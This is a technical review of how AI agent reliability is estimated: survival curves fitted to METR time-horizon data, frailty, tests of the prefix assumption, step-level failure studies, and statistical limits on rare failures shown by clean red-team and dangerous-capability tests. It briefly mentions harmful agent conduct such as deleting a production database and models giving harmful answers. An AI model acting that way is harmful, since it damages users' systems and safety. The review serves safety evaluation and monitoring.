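Hamilton (2026) found it implausible that the hazard would be constant, since in medicine and engineering it usually isn't. Newborn babies, for example, face a high risk of death that drops sharply if they survive. The Weibull curve allows for this with one more parameter:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/H)^κ).

The Weibull curve is the same as Ord's curve when κ = 1, and its hazard falls as tasks get longer if κ is below 1. Hamilton fitted the Weibull curve to METR's data and found κ below 1 for every model. κ was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models of the time and about 0.37 for people.

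METR's published horizons allow a rough check of Hamilton's range for κ. Under a Weibull, an 80% horizon four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon implies a κ between 0.63 and 0.82, which is within that range, although METR's 80% horizons themselves come from logistic fits. For humans, a κ of 0.37 and a 50% horizon of an hour and a half predict 22% success at 12 hours, which is consistent with the slow decline that Ord noticed.

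Hamilton interprets the difference in κ to mean that people who get through the start of a task rarely fail later, while models keep failing throughout. Larger models had lower hazards overall but no lower κ, so size alone might not close the gap. Hamilton is cautious about this, because κ and the scale of the curve are hard to estimate separately and the weaker models failed almost everything. Long tasks also tend to differ from short ones and to be harder, so a falling hazard in the fitted curve doesn't necessarily mean that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works through a single task.

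The Weibull and logistic curves each scored better for seven AI models on the Bayesian information criterion, which balances fit against the number of parameters. The logistic scored slightly better in a joint analysis of all the AI models.

Ord has since accepted that the hazard falls, mainly because κ was below 1 for every model. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull to the logistic as the more plausible mechanism, but considers 99% horizons deeply uncertain under either model.

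In its own comparison, METR also found little difference between curves. It fitted about ten kinds to its data and tested each on task families left out of the fit. The best was a logistic with the same slope for every model, which suggests that the data are too noisy to estimate a separate slope for each. The Weibull, most of the other logistic versions and a local regression did about equally well. For Opus 4.6, the choice among reasonable curves changed the 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of two.

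### Estimating the shape from the data

The logistic, exponential and Weibull curves all assume that difficulty grows smoothly with human time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption. They reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks, and replaced the straight line in the logistic fit with a flexible curve f:

ln(S/(1 − S)) = a − b·f(log₂ t).

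Here a measures the model's ability, while b and f are the same for all models. The only constraints on f are that it is smooth and that difficulty can't fall as human time rises. METR had also tried flexible curves, but fitted a separate one to each model, which leaves much less data for each curve than sharing f across all 26 models.

The result is close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. Tasks that take a person half an hour are, on average, barely harder for AI than tasks that take a few minutes. A model whose horizon rises from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon rises from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both increases are tenfold. None of the three formulas has this flat stretch.

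A flat stretch of the curve also makes the horizon less stable. With β = 1, a five-percentage-point increase in the success rate near the middle of the curve raises the 50% horizon by about 22%. If the curve is a quarter as steep there, the same increase more than doubles the horizon.

Nguyen and Fithian's second model gives each task its own difficulty, which may be above or below f, and allows tasks in the same family to resemble each other. It also allows repeated attempts by one AI model at the same task to be correlated, as they are in the data. If attempts were independent given the logistic curve, about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts would be all successes or all failures, but 83% were.

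To compare the statistical models, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted each group from the other four. Both of their models had better average scores than the shared-slope logistic on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly GPT-4's generation. For the strongest AI models, the old and new curves nearly coincide, so the flat stretch changes estimates of past progress more than current estimates. It is also a reason for caution about extrapolation, since Nguyen and Fithian don't see why difficulty should keep rising in a straight line for tasks longer than those tested.

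### Three curves with the same 50% horizon

The next table compares the three formulas for an agent with a 50% horizon of 60 minutes.

| | Log-logistic, β = 1 | Constant hazard | Weibull, κ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 6-minute tasks | 91% | 93% | 87% |
| Success on 30-minute tasks | 67% | 71% | 65% |
| Success on 2-hour tasks | 33% | 25% | 32% |
| Success on 10-hour tasks | 9% | 0.1% | 3% |
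| Task length for 80% success | 15 minutes | 19 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Task length for 99% success | 36 seconds | 52 seconds | 9 seconds |
| Task length for 99.9% success | 3.6 seconds | 5.2 seconds | 0.3 seconds |

On ten-hour tasks, the log-logistic gives a success rate three times that of the Weibull and about 90 times that of the constant hazard. Estimates of how often an agent might complete a dangerous project well beyond its horizon therefore depend heavily on the choice of curve, and the constant hazard gives the lowest estimate.

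The ranking is different for short tasks. Under both the log-logistic with β = 1 and the constant hazard, their failure rate is roughly proportional to t, so a task ten times shorter fails about a tenth as often. Under the Weibull, the failure rate is proportional to t^0.7, so a task has to be 27 times shorter to fail a tenth as often. At β = 1, the log-logistic predicts slightly more failures on easy tasks than the constant hazard does, so Hamilton's objection that it makes such failures look almost impossible holds only against a curve like the Weibull or when β is larger.

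Hamilton also reports that the Weibull gives shorter horizons than the logistic, but lists both a tenfold and a hundredfold gap at 99.9% success, so at least one of the two success rates must be a misprint. For the curves in the table, the logistic's horizon is about 4 times the Weibull's at 99% success, 11 times at 99.9% and 31 times at 99.99%.

All the lengths in the table scale with the horizon. For an agent with a 27-hour horizon, the task length for 99.9% success would be 97 seconds under the log-logistic, 2.3 minutes under the constant hazard and 8.5 seconds under the Weibull. There may also be no task length short enough for 99.9% success. One curve that METR tried multiplies every success rate by 0.995, to allow for occasional failures on even trivial tasks, so it never reaches 99.9%.

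Results near the 50% horizon can't show which curve is right for much shorter or longer tasks. A Weibull with κ = 0.7 and a log-logistic with β = 0.97 are equally steep at the horizon, so they are almost identical near it. Telling them apart on 30-minute tasks, where they differ by 1.4 percentage points, would take about 9,000 independent tasks (for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level). The constant hazard curve is steeper, and distinguishing it from the log-logistic would take about 240 two-hour tasks. This may be why Hamilton found evidence against a constant hazard but couldn't choose between the other two.

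Longer tasks are more informative. About 140 independent ten-hour tasks would be enough to distinguish the log-logistic from the Weibull for this agent, but METR's previous set had only 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. Repeating those tasks more often would add little, since repeated attempts at the same task usually all succeed or all fail.

METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because estimating them would require many more tasks, including very short ones, for which reliable human times are hard to get. A few broken tasks could also determine the result. If one task in 200 has a faulty scoring program that rejects correct answers, even a perfect agent would score only 99.5%.

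## What pooled task results cannot show about failure within a task

METR's data compare different tasks, each with a single length, and the pooled hazard can fall even if the hazard within every task is constant or rising. The data therefore cannot establish Ord's conclusion, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task. Ord drew that conclusion from the Weibull curves that Hamilton fitted to METR's results, and an operator who believed it might relax supervision once a run had got through its early stages.

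### How differences between tasks lower the pooled hazard

Suppose that at every length, half of the tasks are hard for an agent and half are easy. The agent's hazard is constant within each task, with a half-life of 15 minutes of human time on hard tasks and four hours on easy ones.

| Task length | Success on hard tasks | Success on easy tasks | Pooled success | Pooled hazard per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
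| Near zero | 100% | 100% | 100% | 2.5% |
| 15 minutes | 50% | 96% | 73% | 1.8% |
| 1 hour | 6% | 84% | 45% | 0.6% |
| 4 hours | under 0.01% | 50% | 25% | 0.3% |

The pooled hazard falls by a factor of eight, although the hazard on each kind of task is constant. At one hour, hard tasks still make up half of the attempts but only 7% of the successes. Beyond one hour, there are almost no successes on hard tasks left to lose, so the pooled curve declines at the slow rate of the easy tasks. A Weibull fitted to this curve would have κ below 1.

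Statisticians call an unobserved multiplier on a task's hazard its frailty. Differences in frailty affect pooled success rates in the same way that differences between tasks turn exponential durations into a pooled power law. If hazards are exponentially distributed across tasks with mean 1/H, the pooled success rate is exactly 1/(1 + t/H). This is METR's logistic curve with β = 1, even though each task's hazard is constant.

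### Which hazards fit the same curve

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, works out which hazards within a task could lie behind a given pooled curve. In Zhao's model, the agent completes a task of length t with probability

p = e^(−Z·(t/s)^k),

where s is a scale and Z is the task's frailty, shared by all its runs. Z can have any distribution, provided that it is the same at every task length. The shape k works like Hamilton's κ but describes a single task, so a k below 1 means that the task's hazard falls as the work proceeds.

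Zhao proves that a log-logistic pooled curve with slope β is compatible with every k ≥ β but no smaller k. The lower bound follows from the failure rates of short tasks. When t is small, a task's chance of failure is close to Z·(t/s)^k, which shrinks in proportion to t^k. An average over tasks can shrink more slowly than this but not faster. The log-logistic's failure rate shrinks in proportion to t^β, so β can't exceed k.

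If β is smaller than k, some distribution of frailty always produces the curve, but that distribution has an infinite mean and a power-law upper tail with exponent β/k, which is 0.4 if β is 0.8 and k is 2. A minority of tasks would then have to be nearly impossible for the agent even when they take a person only a few minutes. That is extreme but not absurd, since repeated attempts at the same METR task usually all succeed or all fail.

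In the log-logistic model, the 80% horizon is 4^(−1/β) times the 50% horizon, so published values of these two horizons are enough to check which hazards are possible in the model.

| 80% horizon as a share of the 50% horizon | Slope | Possible hazards within a task |
|---|---|---|
| Less than a quarter | β < 1 | Falling, constant or rising |
| A quarter | β = 1 | Constant or rising |
| More than a quarter | β > 1 | Rising |

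Pooled results can show that the hazard rises, if β is above 1, but never that it falls. The 80% horizons in METR's 2025 paper were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, so those curves can't rule out a constant or rising hazard, and measuring them more precisely wouldn't help.

The corresponding rule for a Weibull curve is that k must be at least κ, so the values of κ that Hamilton fitted are lower bounds on k. People may have a lower κ only because difficulty varies more among people attempting a task than among runs of one model, and not because people make fewer mistakes once they are past the start. In one simulation, Zhao gave every task a constant hazard and varied only the frailty, and the fitted κ was 0.53.

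### What two runs of the same task add

If runs of a task are independent, two runs both succeed with probability p², which is e^(−2Z·(t/s)^k). Multiplying the length of the task by 2^(1/k) would also double the exponent. Averaged over tasks, the chance that two runs both succeed is therefore

S(2^(1/k)·t),

where S is the ordinary single-run curve. On an axis where each unit is a doubling of task length, the two-run curve is the single-run curve shifted to the left by 1/k.

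The next table shows the result for an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour and a β of 0.8. The single-run curve is the same in all three rows.

| Shape within a task | Both runs succeed on a one-hour task | Task length at which both runs succeed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| k = 0.8 (falling hazard) | 33% | 25 minutes |
| k = 1 (constant) | 36% | 30 minutes |
| k = 2 (rising) | 43% | 42 minutes |

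If runs of the same task closely agree, the agent nearly always solves some tasks and nearly always fails others, so the tasks differ a lot in difficulty. These differences flatten the pooled curve. For the pooled curve to stay the same, success on each task must fall more steeply with length, which means a larger k.

The differences in the table are small. Even if the single-run curve were known exactly, it would take about 420 one-hour tasks with two runs each to have an 80% chance of distinguishing 36% from 43% at the 5% level. Using tasks of all lengths and running each task more times makes the estimate more precise.

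With more than two runs per task, the analyst should count the pairs of runs in which both succeeded instead of squaring the success rate. A task with four successes in eight runs has 28 pairs, and both runs succeeded in six of them, or 21%. Squaring the success rate gives 25%, which is too high on average. The underlying problem, as *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) explains, is that observed success rates vary between tasks both because of real differences and because each task has only a few runs.

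Comparing the success curve for one attempt with the curve for two successes in two attempts can test whether the average hazard rises or falls with task length, without assuming a Weibull shape. Requiring two successes doubles a task's cumulative hazard. If the average hazard never rises with length, doubling a task's length at most doubles its cumulative hazard, so the two curves must be at least one doubling of length apart at any given success rate. A gap reliably smaller than that is evidence that the average hazard rises over at least part of the range.

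Zhao notes that Merlet Echavarría (2026) had already fitted curves for four successes in a row to METR's data. Averaged over models, the 50% horizon for four successes was about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary one. A constant hazard would make it four times shorter, so the smaller gap implies a shape parameter k of about 1.6. An anonymous paper under review, which Zhao discusses as concurrent work, also finds shape parameters above 1 after correcting for frailty.

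### Assumptions behind the two-run estimate

Estimating k this way relies on conditions that success and failure data mostly can't confirm. Zhao calculated examples of what happens when each condition fails.

| Assumption | Example of the effect if it is false |
|---|---|
| Runs of the same task are independent | A correlation of 0.1 between runs raises the estimate of k from 2 to 2.7 |
| Testers don't choose which tasks to repeat by their difficulty | Repeating hard, long tasks more often lowers k from 1 to 0.87 |
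| Testers don't drop tasks because of their results | Dropping tasks that all models or no models solve lowers k from 1 to 0.59 |
| The mix of task types is the same at every length | A k of 2 can appear as 1.4 or 3.1 |
| Recorded human times are accurate | Random errors lower k by 5% to 10% |

Correlation between runs is a particular concern because testers often launch runs in batches on the same servers. An outage then makes several runs fail at once, which makes the task look difficult and biases the estimate towards a rising hazard. Comparing only runs from different batches removes this source of correlation, but not correlation caused by faults that persist across batches.

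Zhao's estimator also assumes that the single-run curve is log-logistic. Interpreting k as the shape of the hazard within a task requires a further assumption about how short tasks relate to long ones.

### The prefix assumption

Horizon data never include the same task at two lengths. An analyst who treats success rates on one-hour and two-hour tasks as two points on the same survival curve has to assume that the first hour of a two-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao calls this the prefix assumption. It would be false if longer tasks came with larger code bases or longer instructions that made even the first steps harder.

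Suppose an agent completes 60% of one-hour tasks and 30% of two-hour tasks. If the prefix assumption holds, 60% of the two-hour runs get through the first hour and half of those get through the second. The hazard, which is the share of remaining runs that fail in each hour, then rises from 40% to 50%. But suppose only 45% of two-hour runs get through the first hour, because the larger task is harder from the start. Two-thirds of those must then get through the second hour to give the same 30% completion rate, so the hazard falls from 55% to 33%.

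Final results are the same in both cases, so even a more sophisticated estimator couldn't use them to tell the cases apart. Zhao proves that this problem is general. Whenever a task's success rate doesn't rise with length, some model that satisfies the prefix assumption fits its final results exactly. Final results can refute the assumption only in special cases, such as when the agent succeeds more often on the longer version.

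If the cumulative hazard grows as a power of progress within a task and also as a power of the task's total length, the estimate of k from final results measures the sum of the two powers. An estimated k of 1.3 could come from a hazard that falls within the task, with a shape of 0.8, and a length effect of 0.5.

### Four tests of the prefix assumption

Zhao tested the assumption on a chain of arithmetic steps. The model receives a starting value and two lists of numbers. At each step it multiplies the current value by a number from the first list, adds a number from the second and reports the result. A 24-step task is the first half of the corresponding 48-step task, so a script can score the same 24 steps in both.

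Each of the four experiments used 100 new instances of the task and ran each instance eight times at each length. Three tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and the fourth tested gpt-oss-20b. Zhao wrote down the design and main analysis of each experiment before seeing its results, but did not deposit these plans with an outside registry.

| Experiment | Steps scored | Drop in the share of runs with all those steps correct (95% interval) |
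|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, pilot | First 24, in tasks of 24 and 48 | 15.5 percentage points (10.7 to 20.1) |
| Qwen3-8B, replication with the pilot's sampling settings | First 24, in tasks of 24 and 48 | 14.0 (9.8 to 18.4) |
| Same replication, with the model's recommended settings | First 24, in tasks of 24 and 48 | 12.8 (8.3 to 17.6) |
| Qwen3-8B, separating the causes | First 24, in tasks of 24 and 48 | 9.5 (5.1 to 14.1) |
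| gpt-oss-20b | First 48, in tasks of 48 and 96 | 31.5 (26.0 to 36.7) |

In the pilot, 697 of 800 runs got the first 24 steps right in the short task, compared with 573 of 800 in the long one. The test compares each instance's results in the two tasks. If length made no difference, an instance would be as likely to do better in the long task as in the short one, so Zhao randomly flipped the signs of the 100 differences thousands of times to see how large an average difference could arise by chance. The assumption that length makes no difference failed in every experiment.

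Longer inputs accounted for the largest part of the effect. A 48-step task needs longer lists, so one condition gave Qwen3-8B the long lists but asked for only the first 24 values. Lengthening the lists lowered its score by 11.5 points, though it added only 144 tokens to the prompt. Asking for 48 values instead of 24 lowered the score by another 1.3 points, which could be chance. An extra sentence telling the model to stop after 24 values seemed to help slightly, which brings the total drop down to 9.5 points. For gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists accounted for 16.9 of the 31.5 points lost, and asking for more steps had a clear effect of 11.4 points.

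Zhao can't tell whether the models had trouble finding the right entry in a longer list or lost accuracy because they wrote more reasoning. On Qwen3-8B with the recommended settings, the longer task added failures mostly late in the steps that both task lengths share. The failure rate on steps 19 to 24 was 1.8% when the task ended at step 24 and 13.4% when it continued to step 48.

The experiments can also test whether the hazard rises within the long task, without the prefix assumption. If a task's average hazard never rises, the chance of getting all 48 steps right must be at least the square of the chance of getting the first 24 right. In every experiment, the average chance for the full task was well below the average of those squares, by about 50 percentage points in the pilot, so the hazard rose on at least some instances. But the rise was smaller than final results suggested. In the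 pilot, the two-run method gave a k of about 7.4 from final results at the two lengths and about 3.8 from checkpoints within the long runs.

These are synthetic problems in which the model uses no tools and gets no feedback. They show that the prefix assumption can fail, but not how badly it fails for coding agents, whose tasks differ in many ways besides length.

### Why the same step can become harder

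Other experiments suggest that the effect isn't limited to chains of arithmetic. Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, selected questions that a model had answered correctly in all three attempts and put several of them in one prompt. With ten graduate-level science questions per prompt, Claude Opus 5 lost about seven percentage points of accuracy. Models also used less reasoning per question as the number of questions grew. The amount typically scaled as the number of questions to the power −0.54, so each of ten questions would get 29% of the reasoning it would get alone. Questions that need long reasoning are affected most.

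Reduced reasoning doesn't obviously explain Zhao's result, since Qwen3-8B wrote more tokens per step in the longer chain. There may be several reasons why a step becomes harder in a larger task.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) avoided the prefix problem in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers. In each turn they named one word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. Since later words arrive only in later turns, the first ten turns are the same however long the conversation lasts. Without written reasoning, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the small open models in the main test, was almost always right on the first turn but got all of the first 15 turns right less than half the time.

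They then edited the conversation history to find out why accuracy fell. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, which suggests that the longer context reduced it. Inserting errors into the history lowered it further. Of these two effects, only that of context length can raise the hazard of a first mistake, because the history contains no errors before then. The effect of errors in the history largely disappeared in models that reason before answering.

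For a coding agent, the code base is available from the start, like Zhao's lists, while test results and tool outputs arrive during the run, like the words in this experiment.

### METR's runs reanalysed

Zhao also applied the two-run method to the public data from METR's two sets of tasks, with about 42,000 runs for the older set and 24,000 for the newer one. The sets share 155 tasks, so agreement between them is not an independent replication.

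The analysis gave no evidence of a falling hazard. Zhao repeated it for many models with different choices of tasks and weights, and the 95% interval for k did not lie entirely below 1 in any of the 626 combinations. This removes the main support for the claim that METR's data show a falling hazard, though it doesn't prove that the hazard isn't falling.

For the strongest models, those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes, many intervals lay entirely above 1.

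| Data used | Models with k clearly above 1, older data | Models with k clearly above 1, newer data |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks with measured human times | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |

Claude Opus 4.6 shows how much frailty can matter. Its pooled curve has a β of about 0.6, which a reader could easily mistake for a steeply falling hazard. The agreement between its repeated runs gives a k of about 1.9, with an interval of 1.1 to 3.4. Using only pairs of runs from different batches gives a similar estimate, but the interval just includes 1.

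The last row of the table casts the most doubt on the claim that hazards rise. Leaving out tasks whose lengths METR's researchers had estimated widens the intervals and also shifts the estimates. Across all eligible models in the newer data, the median k is about 1.5 with all tasks, 1.3 with measured times and 1.0 with estimated times. Zhao suggests that differences in the mix of tasks and errors in human times may be causes, but can't establish either.

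Correlated runs are a smaller concern in the newer data, where the correlation would have to be at least 0.26 to bring the estimate for a strong model down to 1. Zhao's test found no sign of extra correlation within batches, but it detected a true correlation of 0.1 in only 5% to 13% of simulations.

Even if k were estimated perfectly and exceeded 1, interpreting it as a hazard that rises as the agent works would require the prefix assumption. Without that assumption, it means that tasks get harder for the agent faster than human time grows, perhaps because longer tasks have more complicated starting materials. METR's results can't distinguish between these explanations, so they give an operator no reason to relax or tighten supervision late in a run.

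### Studies that follow failure step by step

If a study records when each run fails, it doesn't have to compare tasks of different lengths. But if it pools different models or conditions, differences in their underlying failure rates (frailty) can still distort the results.

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) reports 84,540 episodes based on the marshmallow test, a psychology experiment on delayed rewards. At each of 20 steps, an agent could either take a small reward, which ended the episode, or wait for a larger one at the end. Taking the small reward counted as failure, and episodes in which the agent waited throughout were censored at step 20.

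In the pooled data, 6.2% of agents failed at the first step and 17.6% had failed by the end, so the hazard dropped from 6.2% at the first step to an average of about 0.7% per step after that. Few of the eight models followed this pattern closely. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku had a nearly flat hazard, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek 3.1 failed mostly at the start, and Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small had a second peak late in the episode. A monitor designed around the pooled curve would check less closely just before Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small became more likely to fail.

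Even the curves for single models combine 64 experimental conditions. Telling an agent to act as a child rather than an adult multiplied its odds of failing at a given step by 8.7. Bogdanov and colleagues adjusted for the model and the conditions with a logistic regression on every step of every episode, but a regression can adjust only for recorded differences.

Survivors can also make a harmful factor look protective. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) covers 36,951 turns of conversation with nine models. In each conversation, a model first answered a question correctly and then faced up to eight messages that tried to change its mind. The first wrong answer counted as failure. A sudden change of topic between two messages raised the hazard, while the total change since the start seemed to lower it, which the researchers interpret as adaptation.

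Frailty is a simpler explanation. Only a conversation that has survived several turns can accumulate much change, and such conversations disproportionately involve questions on which the model is hard to sway. The researchers argue that the effect is real because it also appears in a second type of statistical model, which predicts the time to failure directly. But that model uses summaries of each whole conversation. If those summaries stop at the first wrong answer, conversations will show more accumulated change simply because they lasted longer. The paper also describes the quarter of conversations with the most accumulated change as the quickest to fail, which is hard to reconcile with a protective effect.

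Studies of real agent runs have a different problem, because a mistake doesn't always make the run fail. For *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) had people mark the first mistake in 2,518 runs on software, computer-use and science tasks. Agents still completed the task in 30.5% of the runs that contained a mistake. A step was also 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong if the step before it was wrong. Part of that ratio could come from differences between tasks, since runs of hard tasks contain more wrong steps even if no mistake causes another.

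Looking only at failed runs creates another bias. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to trace 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems back to their original fault. The median fault occurred 18% of the way through the run, long before any visible symptom. A constant hazard that produced an average of 3.7 faults per run would put the median first fault at the same point, so the early median does not establish that the hazard starts high and falls. Estimating the hazard would also require the successful runs, which show how many agents got through the early steps safely.

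An agent's run can end when it succeeds, hits an error, asks for help or reaches a limit, but most step-level studies track only one kind of ending. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) explains that the same methods extend to several endings, each with its own hazard at every step. It argues that the main obstacle is a lack of data, since evaluations seldom record how each attempt ended.

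### Repeating runs and scoring fixed checkpoints

Researchers could learn much more about failure within a task if benchmarks repeated runs and recorded whether each run was still correct at preset checkpoints. Some benchmarks already do part of this. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) tested ten open models on 396 tasks in four length bands. It ran each task three times in each of two harnesses and scored subtasks separately. From the shortest band to the longest, the average score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. Pooling the two fields would therefore mix very different effects of length.

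Khanal and colleagues' subtask scores can't serve as checkpoints for measuring the hazard because they ordered the subtasks from easiest to hardest. Agents would fail more often on later subtasks even if working longer didn't make them more likely to fail. Tasks in different length bands also begin differently.

Testing the prefix assumption requires tasks that begin identically. For example, a tester could ask an agent to convert either five or ten modules of a program to a new language, with the same first five in both versions. Comparing success on those five would show whether the larger task makes them harder. A third version could provide all ten modules but ask the agent to convert only the first five, to separate the effect of a larger input from that of a longer assignment.

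The ten-module runs would also show how the hazard changes within a task. If an agent gets the first five of ten equally difficult modules right in 80% of its runs of one task, and its average hazard never rises, it should get all ten right in at least 64% of runs. With many tasks, the tester has to square each task's success rate on the first five modules before averaging, or differences in difficulty between tasks will distort the comparison again. The tester can estimate each square as the share of pairs of runs of that task in which both runs got the first five modules right.

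Running every task at both lengths isn't essential. In each of two experiments, Zhao repeatedly split the 100 instances in half and ran each half at a different length. This detected the violation in all 200 splits of one experiment and in 76% of the splits of the other. Those tasks were highly uniform, so a benchmark of real software projects would probably need more instances.

Agents often repair their own mistakes, so a checkpoint for real work should score the state of the work rather than whether the agent has ever made an error. In the conversion example, the harness could save a copy of the program when the agent starts the sixth module and run the tests for the first five on that copy. Running the same tests again at the end would show how often the agent fixed a module that was broken at the checkpoint, or broke one that had worked.

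## Estimating failures too rare to appear in testing

Checkpoints help analysts study failures that happen often enough to count. But the failures that matter most for safety, such as an agent deleting a company's production database, may never happen in testing. The analyst then knows only how many runs finished without one.

### What a clean test shows

If an agent fails with probability p in each run and the runs are independent, n runs are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

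1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, gives the exact limits for small tests as 13.9% after 20 clean trials and 5.8% after 50.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that showing a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes 29,956 runs without a failure. If one run fails, the total needed rises to about 47,400. Existing safety tests are much smaller. The largest of the eight that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 questions, so a result with no failures shows only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 700. On AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, a model that fails once in 1,000 requests would show no failures 59% of the time.

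The formula requires the number of independent runs, which developers' reports often don't provide. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero or near-zero results that AI developers had published. One OpenAI result came from repeated runs of a single task. Anthropic counted tasks, each with up to 30 attempts, and Google allowed between 5 and 30 attempts depending on the task. A 0% reported without a denominator may also have been rounded down.

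Suppose 30,000 clean runs consist of 25 runs of each of 1,200 tasks, with a correlation of 0.1 between runs of the same task. The design effect of 3.4 would make them equivalent to about 8,800 independent runs. But Kaur warns that this is only an approximation for rare failures, and prefers a model in which each task has its own failure probability, drawn from a beta distribution. Under that model, the runs are equivalent to about 14,800 independent ones, and the upper limit on the failure rate is about 1 in 5,000, instead of the 1 in 10,000 it would be if all the runs were independent. Kaur also points out that when an expert sends a model a hundred messages, each in response to its last answer, they count as one trial.

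### Longer runs and different tasks

The limit applies only to runs like those in the test. If 30,000 one-hour runs had no failures and the hazard is constant, the limit for a ten-hour run is about 1 in 1,000. That limit may be too low if the same steps are harder in a longer task.

Some tests of dangerous abilities divide a long task into milestones and start the agent at each one. In these tests, the outcome to avoid is the agent's success. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) reanalysed a published test in which an agent tried each of four milestones ten times and never succeeded. They calculated how many attempts the agent could make in deployment before its chance of completing the whole task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. The limit is 185 attempts if every failed attempt sends the agent back to the start, but only 10 if the agent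 keeps the milestones it has passed.

The gap is so large because the two risks grow at different rates as the number of attempts, B, increases. With a small success probability p at each milestone, the probability of four successes in a row is about B·p⁴, which grows linearly with B. If the agent keeps its progress, it needs any four successes, and the probability is about (Bp)⁴/24, which grows with the fourth power of B.

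Both answers assume that the agent's chance of reaching a milestone is never higher than it was in the test, whatever happened earlier in the run. This assumption would fail if a single cause made all the milestones easier. Suppose one deployed agent in 100 has a tool that makes all four milestones easy. About one in 100 would then complete the task, but multiplying four separate chances of 1 in 100 gives an estimate of 1 in 100 million.

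A change in the mix of tasks can also make the limit useless. Suppose an agent fails only on one type of task, where it fails 10% of the time, and that type makes up 1 in 100,000 test runs but 1 in 100 real ones. A test of 30,000 runs will have no failures 97% of the time, yet the real failure rate is 1 in 1,000, ten times the apparent limit. Kaur shows that without some assumption linking the two mixes, a test with no failures places no limit on failures in deployment.

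The strength of the link varies in practice. OpenAI measured rates of undesirable behaviour on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and compared them with the rates in its own traffic. The rates spanned four orders of magnitude, and 95% of the predictions from WildChat were within a factor of about 11. A shift of that size would weaken a limit of 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 900. OpenAI has also replayed earlier conversations using a new model before releasing it. According to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, this correctly predicted whether a behaviour would become more or less common 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately challenging prompts, among behaviours whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5. These checks rely on behaviours common enough to measure, so they can't confirm that the link also holds for much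 rarer ones. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), which estimates how often prompts cause extremely long or repetitive outputs, found that the estimates vary substantially with the model and the distribution of prompts.

### How an average hides risky inputs

An average failure rate of 1 in 10,000 could mean that every input (a prompt or task) fails once in 10,000 attempts, or that one input in 10,000 fails every time. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses three measures of risk that separate these cases. The table applies them to a deployment with 10,000 inputs, each run once.

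| Measure | Every input fails 1 time in 10,000 | 1 input in 10,000 always fails |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-input risk: the highest failure probability of any input in the deployment | 0.01% | 100% if such an input appears, which has a 63% chance |
| Frequency of high-risk inputs: the share whose failure probability exceeds a threshold, here 50% | 0 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Aggregate risk: the chance of at least one failure | 63% | 63% |

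Aggregate risk matters most when a single failure on any input would be a disaster, while worst-input risk matters more when someone can find a bad input and reuse it. A developer may be able to block one bad input but not a small risk spread across all inputs.

Running each input many times, rather than once, can distinguish these cases. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most probable next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times with ordinary random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 18%.

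Another language model judged these answers, and its mistakes also add up over many answers. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one of 10,000 harmless answers 63% of the time. The 18% for Olmo suggests that the judge wrongly flagged harmless answers less often than this, at least for that model.

### Forecasting from each input's failure probability

Jones and colleagues use these probabilities to forecast risks in deployments much larger than the test. The method estimates the failure probability p of each of m test inputs, and then converts it to a score:

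ψ = −log(−log p).

The score has no upper limit, while p can't exceed 1, so extending a line through the scores never produces an impossible probability. The method assumes that, among the riskiest inputs, the logarithm of the share of inputs scoring above ψ falls in a straight line. This amounts to a generalised Pareto tail with ξ = 0 on the new scale. An ordinary least-squares line through the ten highest scores gives

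log S(ψ) = aψ + b,

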